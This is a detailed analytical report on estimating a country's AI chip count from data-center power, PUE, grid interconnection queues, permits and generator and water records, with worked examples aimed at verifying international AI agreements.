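# Estimating a country's AI chips from data-center power, cooling and construction records

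## What power records can say about the number of AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), a Google Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) or a Huawei Ascend. Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of these chips at a time. NVIDIA rates one of its accelerators, the H100, at up to 700 watts (W), and the equipment around each chip roughly doubles that. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the building has to remove. A large AI site therefore leaves evidence that outsiders can sometimes obtain, including electricity readings, grid connection filings, permits and overhead images of cooling equipment. With some assumptions about the hardware, an analyst can use this evidence to estimate how many accelerators the site holds.

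Estimates of a country's AI chips would matter if governments agreed to limit AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for such agreements. In the scheme they describe, governments declare most existing accelerators when they join, which brings those chips under supervision, and the other parties then have to look for any that stayed hidden. Five of the eight proposals include monitoring power consumption, which is attractive partly because it need not depend on a government's word, or even its consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions grid data obtained through espionage and devices that measure grid activity, and notes that economists already use energy monitoring to verify economic data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes more generally that computing hardware is physical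 and measurable, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms.

### From the chip to the building

Accelerators sit in servers, which also contain general-purpose processors, memory, storage and network cards. According to NVIDIA, its DGX H100, a typical AI server, holds eight H100s, two general-purpose processors, two terabytes of memory, ten drives and the switches that connect the accelerators.

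Servers are mounted in tall metal cabinets called racks, which stand in rows in a data hall. A data center is one or more data halls together with their electrical and cooling equipment. In its design guide for H100 clusters, NVIDIA (2023) recommends four servers per rack, which comes to 40.8 kilowatts (kW). The guide also allows one or two per rack where power or cooling is limited, so a rack count alone is a poor basis for estimating the number of chips.

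IT power is the power that servers, storage and network equipment use. Facility power is everything the data center uses, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility energy divided by IT energy over a period, usually a year. At a PUE of 1.3, the data center uses another 0.3 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the IT equipment. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes estimates for large AI sites, also uses a peak PUE, which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It expects peak PUE to be slightly above the yearly figure because hot days need more cooling.

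An analyst must also distinguish capacity from consumption. Capacity is the most power a site can supply to its equipment, in megawatts (MW). Consumption is the energy the site uses over a period, in megawatt-hours (MWh). A 100 MW building that ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year would consume 876,000 MWh. A permit or a photograph of the cooling plant is evidence of capacity, while an electricity bill records consumption.

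### The formula and a worked example

The basic calculation has two steps:

IT power = facility power / PUE

chips = IT power / (rated chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Rated chip power, also known as thermal design power (TDP), is the maximum sustained power the manufacturer designed the chip for. Server overhead is the power of a whole AI server divided by the power of its accelerators. IT overhead is total IT power divided by the power of the AI servers, and it accounts for the switches, storage and management machines outside those servers.

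A facility with a capacity of 100 MW and a PUE of 1.3 has 76.9 MW of IT power (100 / 1.3). A DGX H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W for each of its eight chips. Each chip is rated at 700 W, so the server overhead is 1.82. Multiplying 1,275 W by Epoch AI's figure for IT overhead, 1.14, gives 1,454 W per chip. Dividing 76.9 MW by 1,454 W gives about 52,900 H100s, in some 6,600 servers. Dividing 100 MW by 700 W, which ignores the overheads, would give 142,900, or 2.7 times as many.

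The estimate depends heavily on the server's power rating. NVIDIA's data sheet and user guide both give maximum system power usage as about 10.2 kW. The server's six power supplies, at 3.3 kW each, add up to 19.8 kW, but that total could mislead because two of them are backups. The user guide also lists heat output of 38,557 BTU per hour, or 11.3 kW, which conflicts with the power rating because a server cannot steadily give off more heat than the electricity it takes in. NVIDIA's cluster design guide lists 34,804 BTU per hour for the same machine, or 10.2 kW, which makes the lower rating more credible. If 11.3 kW were correct, the estimated number of chips would fall by about a tenth.

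NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document, also gives 5.6 kW as the typical power consumption of the board that carries the eight accelerators.

The IT overhead of 1.14 is less certain. Epoch AI based it on conversations with experts and the reference design of a newer NVIDIA server, the GB200 NVL72, and applies it to every type of chip. According to NVIDIA's H100 design guide, AI servers account for 89.83% of the peak heat load in a full cluster of 127 servers and 1,016 accelerators. This implies an IT overhead of 1.11, close enough to 1.14 that the difference barely matters.

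Omitting the term matters more. In a separate dataset of GPU clusters, Epoch AI does the reverse calculation, estimating peak power from a known number of chips. It multiplies chip power by PUE and by 1.82, a factor it treats as also covering network switches and storage.

Writers on verification often use even rounder numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 MW, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW. Both pairs wanted to know whether a site of that size would be noticeable, and the rounding does no harm there, but it would cause large errors in a count of chips. The table shows how the estimated number of chips in the 100 MW building changes with each of these choices, including Epoch AI's default peak PUEs of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google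 and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

| Inputs | H100s in a 100 MW facility |
|---|---|
| Worked example (PUE 1.3, IT overhead 1.14) | 52,900 |
| IT overhead of 1.11 | 54,200 |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 | 57,300 |
| Peak PUE of 1.4 | 49,100 |
| No separate IT overhead | 60,300 |
| Rule of thumb: 1 kW of facility power per chip | 100,000 |

All of these figures except the rule of thumb are within about 15% of the worked example. The engineering ratios are therefore a fairly minor source of error for a building known to be full of H100s.

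### Capacity gives a ceiling

If an analyst puts a building's capacity into the formula, the result is the maximum number of chips the building could run at full power. The actual number may be anywhere from zero to that maximum, because the building may be half empty or full of ordinary servers.

The maximum number of chips a building can power also depends on how the operator configures them. NVIDIA describes the H100's 700 W power limit as configurable, so an operator can set a lower limit and run more chips on the same supply. If the limit were 500 W and the rest of the server drew the same power as before, each server would need 8.6 kW and the example building could run about 62,800 H100s.

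Metered consumption can give a minimum number of chips. Suppose the same building's meter records 525,600 MWh over a year. Its average draw was then 60 MW, of which 46.2 MW was IT power, and the formula gives about 31,800 H100s running at rated power all year. Chips often draw less than their rating and cannot draw more for long. So if the building holds only H100s and their supporting equipment, the true number is between 31,800 and the ceiling of 52,900.

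The floor is the more useful of the two for testing a declaration, because a government that wants to hide chips will declare too few. If it declares 20,000 H100s in this building, those chips would account for 37.8 MW of facility power at rated power, but the meter shows an average of 60 MW. The government would then have to explain the other 22 MW, which could come from ordinary servers or from 11,800 undeclared H100s.

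An understatement that is larger in number of chips might still pass, though. If a government ran 52,900 chips at part load and declared 40,000, its declaration would be consistent with the same meter reading, and nearly 13,000 chips would go unnoticed. The ceiling does limit how many chips could be hidden at the site.

### Four unknowns

The formula needs more terms before it describes a real building. With capacity as the starting point it becomes:

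chips = IT power capacity × occupancy × AI share / IT power per chip

With metered consumption it becomes:

chips = average IT power × AI share / (IT power per chip × load factor)

Occupancy is the fraction of the built capacity that holds installed equipment. The metered version omits it because empty racks draw no power. AI share is the fraction of the data center's IT power that serves accelerators and their servers, and it affects both versions equally. Scher and Thiergart cited a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-center power went to non-AI work, which is one reason they would rather track chips than buildings.

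Load factor is the average power drawn over a period divided by the peak or rated power. It varies because a chip's draw depends on what the chip is doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides that draw into power for executing operations, power for communicating with memory and other devices, and static power that leaks away regardless. NVIDIA's design guide assumes that H100 servers run at or near their peak whenever they have AI work. In the example, the meter reading implies 35,300 chips at a load factor of 0.9 and 52,900 at 0.6.

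The fourth unknown is the chip generation, which determines the IT power per chip. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence of which chips a building holds, it infers them from who owns the site and when it opened, using its own estimates of which chips each company held at the time. For example, it assumes that a Google data center that started up in early 2026 holds a mix of two TPU generations. A power-based estimate can therefore depend on sales records. For servers from makers other than NVIDIA, Epoch AI also applies the GB200 NVL72's combined overhead of 1.74, compared with 2.08 from the H100 figures above.

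These unknowns add much more uncertainty to the estimate than the engineering ratios do. If the 100 MW building is 70% full and half of its IT power goes to AI, the estimate falls from 52,900 H100s to 18,500.

### Counting chips and counting computing capacity

The number of chips is a poor measure of their combined computing power, so analysts use H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak 8-bit performance. AI chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits, and 8-bit formats are common in training. NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H100. This figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that most AI work does not use, so Epoch AI halves it and counts 1,979 trillion operations per second as one H100e.

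The number of chips and the total in H100e can differ even within one product name. NVIDIA also sells an H100 NVL, which is rated at 350 to 400 W and has a listed 8-bit performance of 3,341 trillion operations per second. Each one counts as 0.84 H100e, so 50,000 of them equal about 42,200 H100e. Each also needs less power, so an analyst who assumed the 700 W version would undercount the chips.

An agreement would also have to define the unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit performance, at 989 trillion operations per second. An H100 counts as one under both this definition and Epoch AI's, but a chip that ran 8-bit work no faster than 16-bit work would count for twice as much under the draft's. The draft also forbids clusters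 of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s fill two DGX servers, or half a rack, whereas a 1% error for the example building amounts to 529 chips.

A count of GB200s can be ambiguous because it may refer to modules or GPUs. NVIDIA's GB200 module contains two B200 GPUs, and the GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 modules, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 GPUs, but a literal reader could take them to mean 100,000. Anyone declaring a number of GB200s would need to specify whether it refers to modules or GPUs before it could be compared with a power reading.

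## Electricity consumption and the correction for cooling overhead

An electricity meter records energy, so an analyst has to convert its readings into power before using the chip formula. One terawatt-hour (TWh), or a million megawatt-hours, averages 114 MW when spread over a year. Under the assumptions of the worked example, that would run about 60,400 H100s at rated power.

### What utilities record and who sees it

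A household's electricity bill usually depends on the energy it used that month. Large customers often also pay for their peak demand, the highest average draw over any single interval (typically 15 or 30 minutes) in the billing period. To calculate this, the utility needs a meter that stores a reading for every interval. According to the *Background Notes* from Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO), the network company ESB Networks monitors large energy users in 15-minute periods, and the largest data centers generally fall into that group.

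Interval readings can raise the minimum number of chips estimated at a site, because all the equipment drawing power during a short peak must be there at the same time. The example building's yearly average of 60 MW implied at least 31,800 H100s. If the building drew 80 MW for 15 minutes on a busy afternoon, the minimum would rise to about 42,300 at a PUE of 1.3. If hot weather had pushed the PUE to 1.4 at that moment, the minimum would be 39,300, still well above the estimate from the yearly average.

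Outsiders rarely see these readings. The customer and the utility have them, and a statistics office may obtain them under a special legal power. According to the CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption* (2025), the office may use the data only for statistics and may not disclose details of an identifiable business to any other government department. Even an Irish ministry drawing up a declaration of AI chips would therefore need another legal route to a data center's meter readings. The same document notes that some readings are estimates and that some of the actual readings come from the data center itself. An inspector would want to know how each reading was obtained, because a customer could misreport its own consumption.

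### National figures

Ireland's national figure comes from these meters. The CSO reported in July 2026 that data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2025, an average of 875 MW. That was 23% of the country's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015.

Data centers do not have to report anything for this statistic. ESB Networks supplies readings for every meter on the mains but does not label the data centers, so the CSO has to find them among about 2.6 million meters. Among customers that use more than half a gigawatt-hour a year, it searches for the names of known data centers and checks particular business parks. It also examines every meter above one gigawatt-hour. If a customer uses a lot of electricity without having many employees or another explanation, such as making cement, the CSO assumes it is a data center.

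One gigawatt-hour a year is an average of 114 kW, enough for about 60 H100s under the example's assumptions. The search can therefore find small AI sites, although a cluster at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would use about 0.26 GWh a year and could be missed. A bigger weakness is that the CSO is looking for businesses that have no reason to hide. If someone put a server hall on a cement works' meter, the office would probably attribute its consumption to cement production.

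The Irish figures do not separate AI from other computing. Consumption grew by 690 GWh between 2024 and 2025, or 79 MW on average. That increase could come from 41,700 H100s running at rated power or from ordinary servers.

Quarterly totals can mislead because quarters differ in length. Irish data centers used 1,830 GWh in the last quarter of 2024 and 1,821 GWh in the first quarter of 2025, but the latter was two days shorter, and average power rose from 829 MW to 843 MW. The CSO may also revise any year's figures, partly because a new data center can start out below the CSO's search thresholds.

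The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators in the European Union to report on any data center with at least 500 kW of installed IT equipment. Each May, they must submit figures for the previous calendar year, including installed IT power, total energy use and the energy that reached the IT equipment. The two energy figures give the site's own PUE, and comparing IT energy with installed IT power shows how much of that power the equipment used on average. For example, a site with 50 MW of installed equipment and 262,800 MWh of IT energy averaged 30 MW, or 60% of its installed power.

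Operators do not have to report the number or type of accelerators they have. They report floor area, storage capacity and a server performance score, which they can look up by the part number of a general-purpose processor. The 500 kW reporting threshold excludes sites with fewer than about 340 H100s. The trade association EUDCA points out that data centers serving only defense or civil protection are also exempt, and a government could hide chips there. Many operators that should have reported did not. About 770 sites, roughly 36% of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

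Each EU government can see the reports from its own territory, and the Commission can see them all, but both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced this confidentiality rule to lobbying by Microsoft and DigitalEurope, an industry group. The public gets national totals for the sites that reported. According to InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), the Commission cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers across the EU used 68 TWh in 2024 and will use 114 TWh in 2030. An earlier article by the European Commission (2025) gave 70 TWh for 2024.

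The United States collects its regular statistics on electricity use from suppliers. Utilities report their sales to residential, commercial, industrial and transportation customers on the Energy Information Administration's annual Form EIA-861. Most data centers fall into the commercial total, together with offices and shops. The agency's Form EIA-930 gives hourly demand, but for whole regions of the grid. Neither form lists data centers separately, so neither shows how much electricity AI uses.

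China's National Energy Administration publishes monthly electricity consumption for primary, secondary and tertiary industry and for households. Data centers are counted in tertiary industry, which also includes shops, hotels and much else, so an outsider cannot separate their consumption from the total.

For both countries, analysts therefore have to rely on models. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) reviewed more than 100 publications and rated their methods. The lowest-rated studies extrapolated from proxies such as internet traffic and estimated global consumption in 2023 at 480 to 2,000 TWh. The better studies estimated 190 to 560 TWh. As a check, Kamiya and Coroamă analyzed the energy data of 60 of the largest operators and estimated 300 to 380 TWh. Such company data are useful for a global total, but when a company reports one figure for all its sites, that figure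 does not show how much it used in each country.

| Data centers in | Electricity per year | Average power | How the figure was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2025 | 7.7 TWh | 0.87 GW | Meter readings (CSO) |
| European Union, 2024 | 68–70 TWh | 7.8–8.0 GW | Estimates cited by the Commission (InfoCom, European Commission) |
| United States, 2023 | 120–195 TWh | 13.7–22.3 GW | Review of published estimates (Kamiya and Coroamă) |
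| China, 2023 | 70–130 TWh | 8.0–14.8 GW | Review of published estimates (Kamiya and Coroamă) |

The ranges for the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement are very wide. The American range is 75 TWh wide, enough to run 4.5 million H100s under the worked example's assumptions, and the Chinese range is 60 TWh wide, enough for 3.6 million. The studies that Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed put AI's worldwide consumption at only 10 to 50 TWh at the time. Totals this uncertain are no use for testing a declaration. Readings from individual sites might be useful, but a foreign government would have to obtain them.

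### Reconstructing a grid from outside

A government that cannot get a rival's electricity figures can try to work out where the power goes. In 1958, the CIA tried to estimate how much power the Soviet Union was supplying to its atomic plants in the Urals. One plant enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping it as a gas through a long series of porous barriers. This process needs so much electricity that the power supply was a clue to how much enriched uranium the plant could produce.

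In *The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), CIA analyst Henry Lowenhaupt described how analysts reconstructed the Urals power grid to estimate the electricity supply to Soviet atomic plants. The Soviet magazine *Ogonek* had printed a photograph of the grid's control room in Sverdlovsk, with a diagram of the network visible on the wall. The analysts compared this diagram with information from other sources.

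The case is good evidence that outsiders can trace a power supply to a secret site, but weaker evidence that they can measure it precisely. A network diagram contains no meter readings, and establishing the error would require the plants' own load records. Even a perfect power figure would have left the uranium output uncertain, because output depended on the technology inside the site. Centrifuges, which the Soviet Union adopted for enrichment in the following years, do the same work with a small fraction of the electricity. An analyst who knows a data center's power but not its chip generation has a similar problem.

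### Choosing a PUE

Published PUE values differ a lot. Epoch AI considered several of them when it set its default peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data-center operators, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses 1.35 for a typical colocation data center, where the operator rents space and power to other companies. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. In Europe, the trade association EUDCA gives 1.39 for colocation and 1.85 for enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use.

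| PUE | Source of the value | H100s on an average of 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's data centers | 63,100 |
| 1.35 | SemiAnalysis, typical colocation site | 50,900 |
| 1.39 | EUDCA, European colocation | 49,500 |
| 1.44 | Uptime Institute, sites of 30 MW or more | 47,800 |
| 1.85 | EUDCA, European enterprise sites | 37,200 |

Dividing a building's electricity consumption by an overhead ratio of 1.44 instead of 1.09 cuts the estimated number of chips by 24%. An analyst who knows that Google runs the building can avoid most of that error. The error is harder to avoid when the operator is unidentified and the country publishes little about its data centers.

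PUE varies partly because of climate, so two data centers of the same design will have different PUEs in different places, as EUDCA notes. Operators in the EU must report cooling degree days, which measure how far and for how long the outside temperature was above the level at which cooling is needed, so regulators can account for climate when they compare sites.

PUE also changes over the year at a single site. Suppose a building has a yearly PUE of 1.25 but reaches 1.35 in July. An analyst who divided July's meter reading by the yearly figure would overestimate the number of chips by 8%. Epoch AI expects peak PUE to be higher with air cooling than with evaporative cooling, which uses water, because air cooling is less efficient.

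A half-empty data center tends to have a higher PUE than a full one, because some of its equipment uses power regardless of how many servers are running. For example, a data center with 10 MW of fixed overhead and another 0.2 MW for every megawatt of IT power has a PUE of 1.3 at 100 MW of IT power. At 40 MW of IT power, it uses 58 MW in total and its PUE is 1.45. An analyst who applied the design value of 1.3 to that 58 MW would estimate 44.6 MW of IT power, which is 12% too high.

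Reported PUE values may also make a data center look more efficient than it is, because they depend partly on where the operator measures IT energy. The EU's standard method measures it at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed system that protects the servers from outages. Electricity lost in the cables and distribution units between there and the racks therefore counts as IT energy, which lowers the PUE and makes the chip estimate slightly too high. Energy used by fans inside the servers also counts as IT energy, although the fans do part of the cooling. This has little effect on the chip estimate, because the power rating of a complete server already includes its fans.

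Commercial operators have an incentive to report a low PUE, and a proposed efficiency label may strengthen that incentive in Europe. The European Commission proposed the label in September 2026 for every data center in the reporting scheme. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the best grade would require a PUE of 1.15 or less, and the worst would apply above 1.9. The first labels are due by August 15, 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Analysts would then have a published PUE for individual buildings, but according to InfoCom, the scheme does not make a site's total electricity consumption public.

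A government hiding chips would have the opposite incentive, because passing off some of the electricity as cooling would make its meter readings imply fewer accelerators. In the example building, which averages 60 MW, a PUE of 1.3 implies at least 31,800 H100s, while a PUE of 1.85 implies at least 22,300. An inspector looking for a safe minimum should therefore start from the highest PUE plausible for the building, even though this weakens the test. Reading the meters on the IT equipment directly would be better, because it removes the need to assume a PUE. The Commission already requires operators to keep records of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, and an audit could start from those records.

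### What meters miss

A single meter may measure the combined electricity use of several kinds of equipment. In a colocation building, dozens of customers may share one grid connection. A server hall inside a factory may share a meter with the machinery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists two ways to evade monitoring: masking a data center's energy use and putting the data center in a power plant. A large coal plant uses tens of megawatts for its own pumps, fans and mills, so another 10 MW might not attract attention. That would be enough to run about 5,300 H100s. The same paper concludes that coarse energy measurements may only catch large violations.

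On-site generation leaves a larger gap in utility records. A data center can supply some or all of its own power with gas turbines, as xAI did for part of the load at its Memphis site. If turbines supplied 40 MW of the example building's average of 60 MW, the utility's meter would correctly record only 20 MW, and the estimated minimum number of H100s would fall from 31,800 to 10,600.

The Irish statistics cover only mains connections, so they miss electricity generated on site. Daly (2024) describes a shift toward on-site gas generation at Irish data centers, so the metered total may increasingly understate what they use. Epoch AI thinks almost every data center will eventually connect to the grid, even if it starts with its own power plant to open sooner. If so, grid meters are least reliable early in a site's life, when a verifier might most want to know what is in it.

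Gas deliveries are also recorded, but the records are harder to interpret. A turbine that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity needs 2.5 MWh of gas per MWh of electricity. Running the example building on these turbines alone would take about 1.3 TWh of gas a year. An analyst who saw only the gas bill would have to guess the efficiency. The same gas would supply an average of 45 MW at 30% efficiency and 82 MW at 55%. That range is wider than the one from choosing between Google's PUE and the Uptime Institute's average.

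Accurate utility records could still miss most of a site's power if it comes from on-site generators. The EU's reporting rules require operators to measure energy at every supply to the data center, including backup generators. Parties to an AI agreement would need similar access to generator meters.

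## Grid connection requests, permits and generator filings

A developer needs a grid connection and several permits before a data center can open, so the paperwork starts years before a meter can record any power use. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a forecast of data-center growth in Texas by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, reports that developers said planning and permitting mostly took four to six years and construction another 1.5 to 2.5. An analyst can therefore learn a site's intended size from the filings before there is any construction to photograph. It is harder to tell from them how much of the site the developer will build, or how much power it will draw once finished.

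### From request to full load

A developer begins by asking the local utility for a connection of a certain size. In Texas, each grid study costs the developer $14,000, according to the unsigned Compute Law Blog, while a 100 MW data center costs about $3 billion in Epoch AI's cost model. A company that wants one site can therefore easily afford to request connections at several and see which it gets first. The utility AEP Texas requires customers to disclose overlapping requests, prove that they control the site and provide construction money upfront, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

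The next step is a study of whether the network can carry the load. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, reviews these studies and may approve only part of a request. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), the remaining megawatts go back to the earliest stage of the queue and stay there until someone finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels.

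The developer takes on larger costs when it signs a connection agreement. In November 2026, staff at the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed a standard contract, which National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* summarizes. The customer would pay the full cost of its own connection equipment and make non-refundable payments toward transmission equipment. Its minimum bill would be based on the peak demand in the contract, so a company that contracted for 200 MW and used 50 MW might pay for capacity it never needed. ERCOT and the commission's staff could also audit the customer, a right that inspectors under an AI agreement would want too. Compute Law Blog also mentions a proposed fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would be $5 million for a 100 MW site, or less than 0.2% of the project's cost.

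The site also needs a substation, which lowers the grid's voltage. The substation's transformers limit how much grid power the site can receive, but adding up their ratings may overstate the limit because many sites have a spare transformer. Once the equipment is ready, the grid operator approves energization and the site may start drawing power.

A data center's power consumption can stay far below the approved amount for years. Rosenberg and colleagues had meter readings from 54 Texas data centers, covering between one and almost six years each. On average, the sites used 20% of their approved connection in the first 1,000 days and 30% by day 2,000. The sample includes cryptocurrency mines, which often shut down when electricity is expensive, so AI sites may use a larger share.

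ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) reports that peak consumption averaged 49.8% of the power requested at data centers that entered service between 2022 and 2024.

A 100 MW connection could supply the worked example's 52,900 H100s, but a peak draw of 49.8 MW would run only 26,300 at rated power, and an average draw of 20 MW only 10,600. The gap could come from half-empty halls or lightly loaded servers, and the filings don't show which.

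### The Texas queue

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had 63 GW of connection requests from large users at the end of 2024, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By late July 2026 the total was 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, and roughly 90% of it came from data centers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026).

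If the requests were met in full, the data centers' share would power about 226 million H100s, but nobody expects that. The requests in Texas alone are about 19 times Kamiya and Coroamă's highest figure for all American data centers in 2023.

The queue becomes more informative when ERCOT splits it by stage. ERCOT (2026) published this breakdown in its monthly report for April, when the total was 445.8 GW:

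| Stage | Meaning | GW |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | ERCOT cannot yet begin a review, or has declined to approve the megawatts | 321 |
| Under review | ERCOT is reviewing the studies | 93.7 |
| Requirements met | The project has met the Section 9.5 requirements in ERCOT's planning rules | 22 |
| Approved to energize | The site may draw power but is not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Observed energized | The site is operating | 5.9 |

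Nearly three quarters of the requested power was at the first stage, and 1.3% belonged to operating sites. Even the last row is unsuitable for measuring AI computing, because it includes cryptocurrency mines and factories. It also adds up each site's highest recorded draw, and those peaks occurred at different times.

In its March 2026 presentation, ERCOT compared 9,042 MW approved to energize with a monthly peak of 3,883 MW, which is 43% of the approved amount. The slide dates the peak to March 2025, so either the date is a mistake or the two numbers are a year apart.

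Analysts could try to discount the requests in the queue based on past projects, as ERCOT did in its 2025 forecast. ERCOT assumed that every project would start 180 days late, the average delay for earlier ones, and counted 49.8% of the power that data centers requested. It made a further cut to requests backed only by a utility officer's letter, without a signed customer agreement. Of such projects due in 2024, 55.4% had energized, so with both cuts ERCOT counted 27.6 MW of every 100 MW that data centers requested this way.

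That discount comes from a period when the queue was much shorter, and many of the newer requests are probably weaker. Applying it to the data-center requests of July 2026 would still leave 118 GW, more than the whole state's record demand. ERCOT's next forecast had the same problem, reaching about 368 GW for 2032. Few stakeholders thought this credible, according to ERCOT (2026). ERCOT proposed reducing it with either the historical success rate of large computing projects or a new sorting process called Batch Zero, and the state's regulators chose Batch Zero in June.

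Withdrawals barely show in the queue's total because new requests arrive so quickly. ERCOT's March presentation mentions some cancellations, which slightly shortened the queue, and 137 new submissions totaling about 140 GW that staff had not yet added.

Checking projects individually gives better evidence of speculation. Rosenberg and colleagues examined 40 of the 244 requests in a log from Texas utilities, using permits, satellite images, press reports and interviews with developers. They concluded that these 40 included most of the viable projects in the log. Their forecasts for installed capacity in 2027 still ranged from 19.4 to 39.4 GW. An analyst forecasting Texas's capacity a year or two ahead should expect an error of that size even before making any assumptions about chips.

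### The audit

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in Texas's interconnection queue. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reported that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero and stopped approving the energization of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

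Part of the audit checks whether projects are ready to build. Developers have to produce evidence such as a lease or deed and permits, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT's provisional sorting in September had already removed most of the requested power. National Law Review gives these totals, which include some large users other than data centers:

| Batch Zero category | Projects | GW |
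|---|---|---|
| Base load: mature projects that keep their full allocation | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load: ERCOT will work out how much the grid can serve | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded: not advanced enough | 373 | 302.2 |

Base load is the most credible of these categories, but 66.4 GW is still about 11 times the load ERCOT had observed operating in April. Data Center Frontier points out that a place in Batch Zero does not guarantee construction either.

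The other part of the audit is a survey of 461 data centers, with more than 250 questions on topics such as power, cooling, water and ownership. Respondents must attest that their answers are accurate. By early December, 95% of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The response rate in the EU's first round of reporting was about 36%. The threat to withhold grid access probably explains much of the difference, since Texas developers had failed to answer earlier state surveys about water. Parties to an AI agreement might need a similar threat to get complete answers from companies. They would also need different questions, because none of the survey's nine sections is specifically about computing hardware.

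The public will see little of this information. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential, then later asked developers to let it publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and coordinates. Only six projects had indicated they were willing by December 3. ERCOT then offered to publish a project's county instead of its coordinates, and it will not name the projects that decline.

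ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and present the results to the commission on December 17. National Law Review reported no known notice lifting the grid pause as of November 28. A separate pause on environmental permits, which Abbott had ordered in September, ended in mid-November.

### Generators

Most large data centers have diesel generators in case the grid fails. The generators pollute the air, so the developer normally needs an air quality permit, and the permit documents give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Epoch AI also finds blueprints, addresses, owners' names and the planned number of buildings in the permit applications.

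Total generator capacity is often a good guide to a site's peak power. Customers of a bank or cloud service expect it to keep working through an outage, so its data centers need enough generators to run the servers and cooling at peak load. If a permit lists 48 generators of 2.5 MW each, or 120 MW in total, and the operator keeps eight as spares, the other 40 can support a 100 MW facility. An analyst who counted the spares would overestimate the number of chips by a fifth.

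Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A likely reason is that training can tolerate interruptions. A company that regularly saves a model's progress loses only the work since the last save, so it may back up the cooling, storage and network and let most of the accelerators stop during an outage. Batteries or an on-site power plant can also replace some of the diesel generators.

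This exception makes the estimate too low, which could let a government under-declare its chips. If a 100 MW site had only 30 MW of backup, an analyst who assumed full backup would estimate 15,900 H100s. The government could then declare 16,000 and hide almost 37,000, and its declaration would still roughly match the estimate.

Gas turbines need air permits too, whether they provide backup or the main supply. Epoch AI used turbine permits, land-use maps and images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. The estimate was 691 MW when 404 Media published *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The site combines older data centers, rented space and weatherproof tents, so an analyst could not have estimated its capacity by multiplying the size of one building.

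Plans for a power plant can also be a very early clue. Cleanview, a company that sells data about energy projects, identified Amazon's plan for a 7.65 GW gas plant in West Texas to power a data-center campus, and Amazon confirmed it a few days later. At the worked example's rate, that much power would run about four million H100s, but the plan doesn't show how many Amazon will install or when.

Analysts may also have to search more than one jurisdiction, since xAI put turbines for a Memphis site across the state line in Mississippi.

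### Water, building and tax records

Water bills can give a rough check on a data center's power use. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kWh of heat, so cooling towers that removed 100 MW entirely by evaporation would use about 3.6 million liters a day. An analyst could work backward from water use to heat, although towers also discharge some water to keep minerals from building up. The method fails at sites that cool with air and use little water. Permits sometimes also give the cooling towers' capacity, as one for a Google site in Omaha does.

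Building permits can give the number and floor area of the buildings, and inspection records can help date the construction. Epoch AI considers permits among the most reliable sources about future plans, but developers change their schedules and the size of their projects. Developers' own progress reports can be less reliable than permits. Fermi America's website claimed that it had finished the first stage of construction at its Project Matador site, but Cleanview checked satellite images and found that none of the data-center buildings had started to go up.

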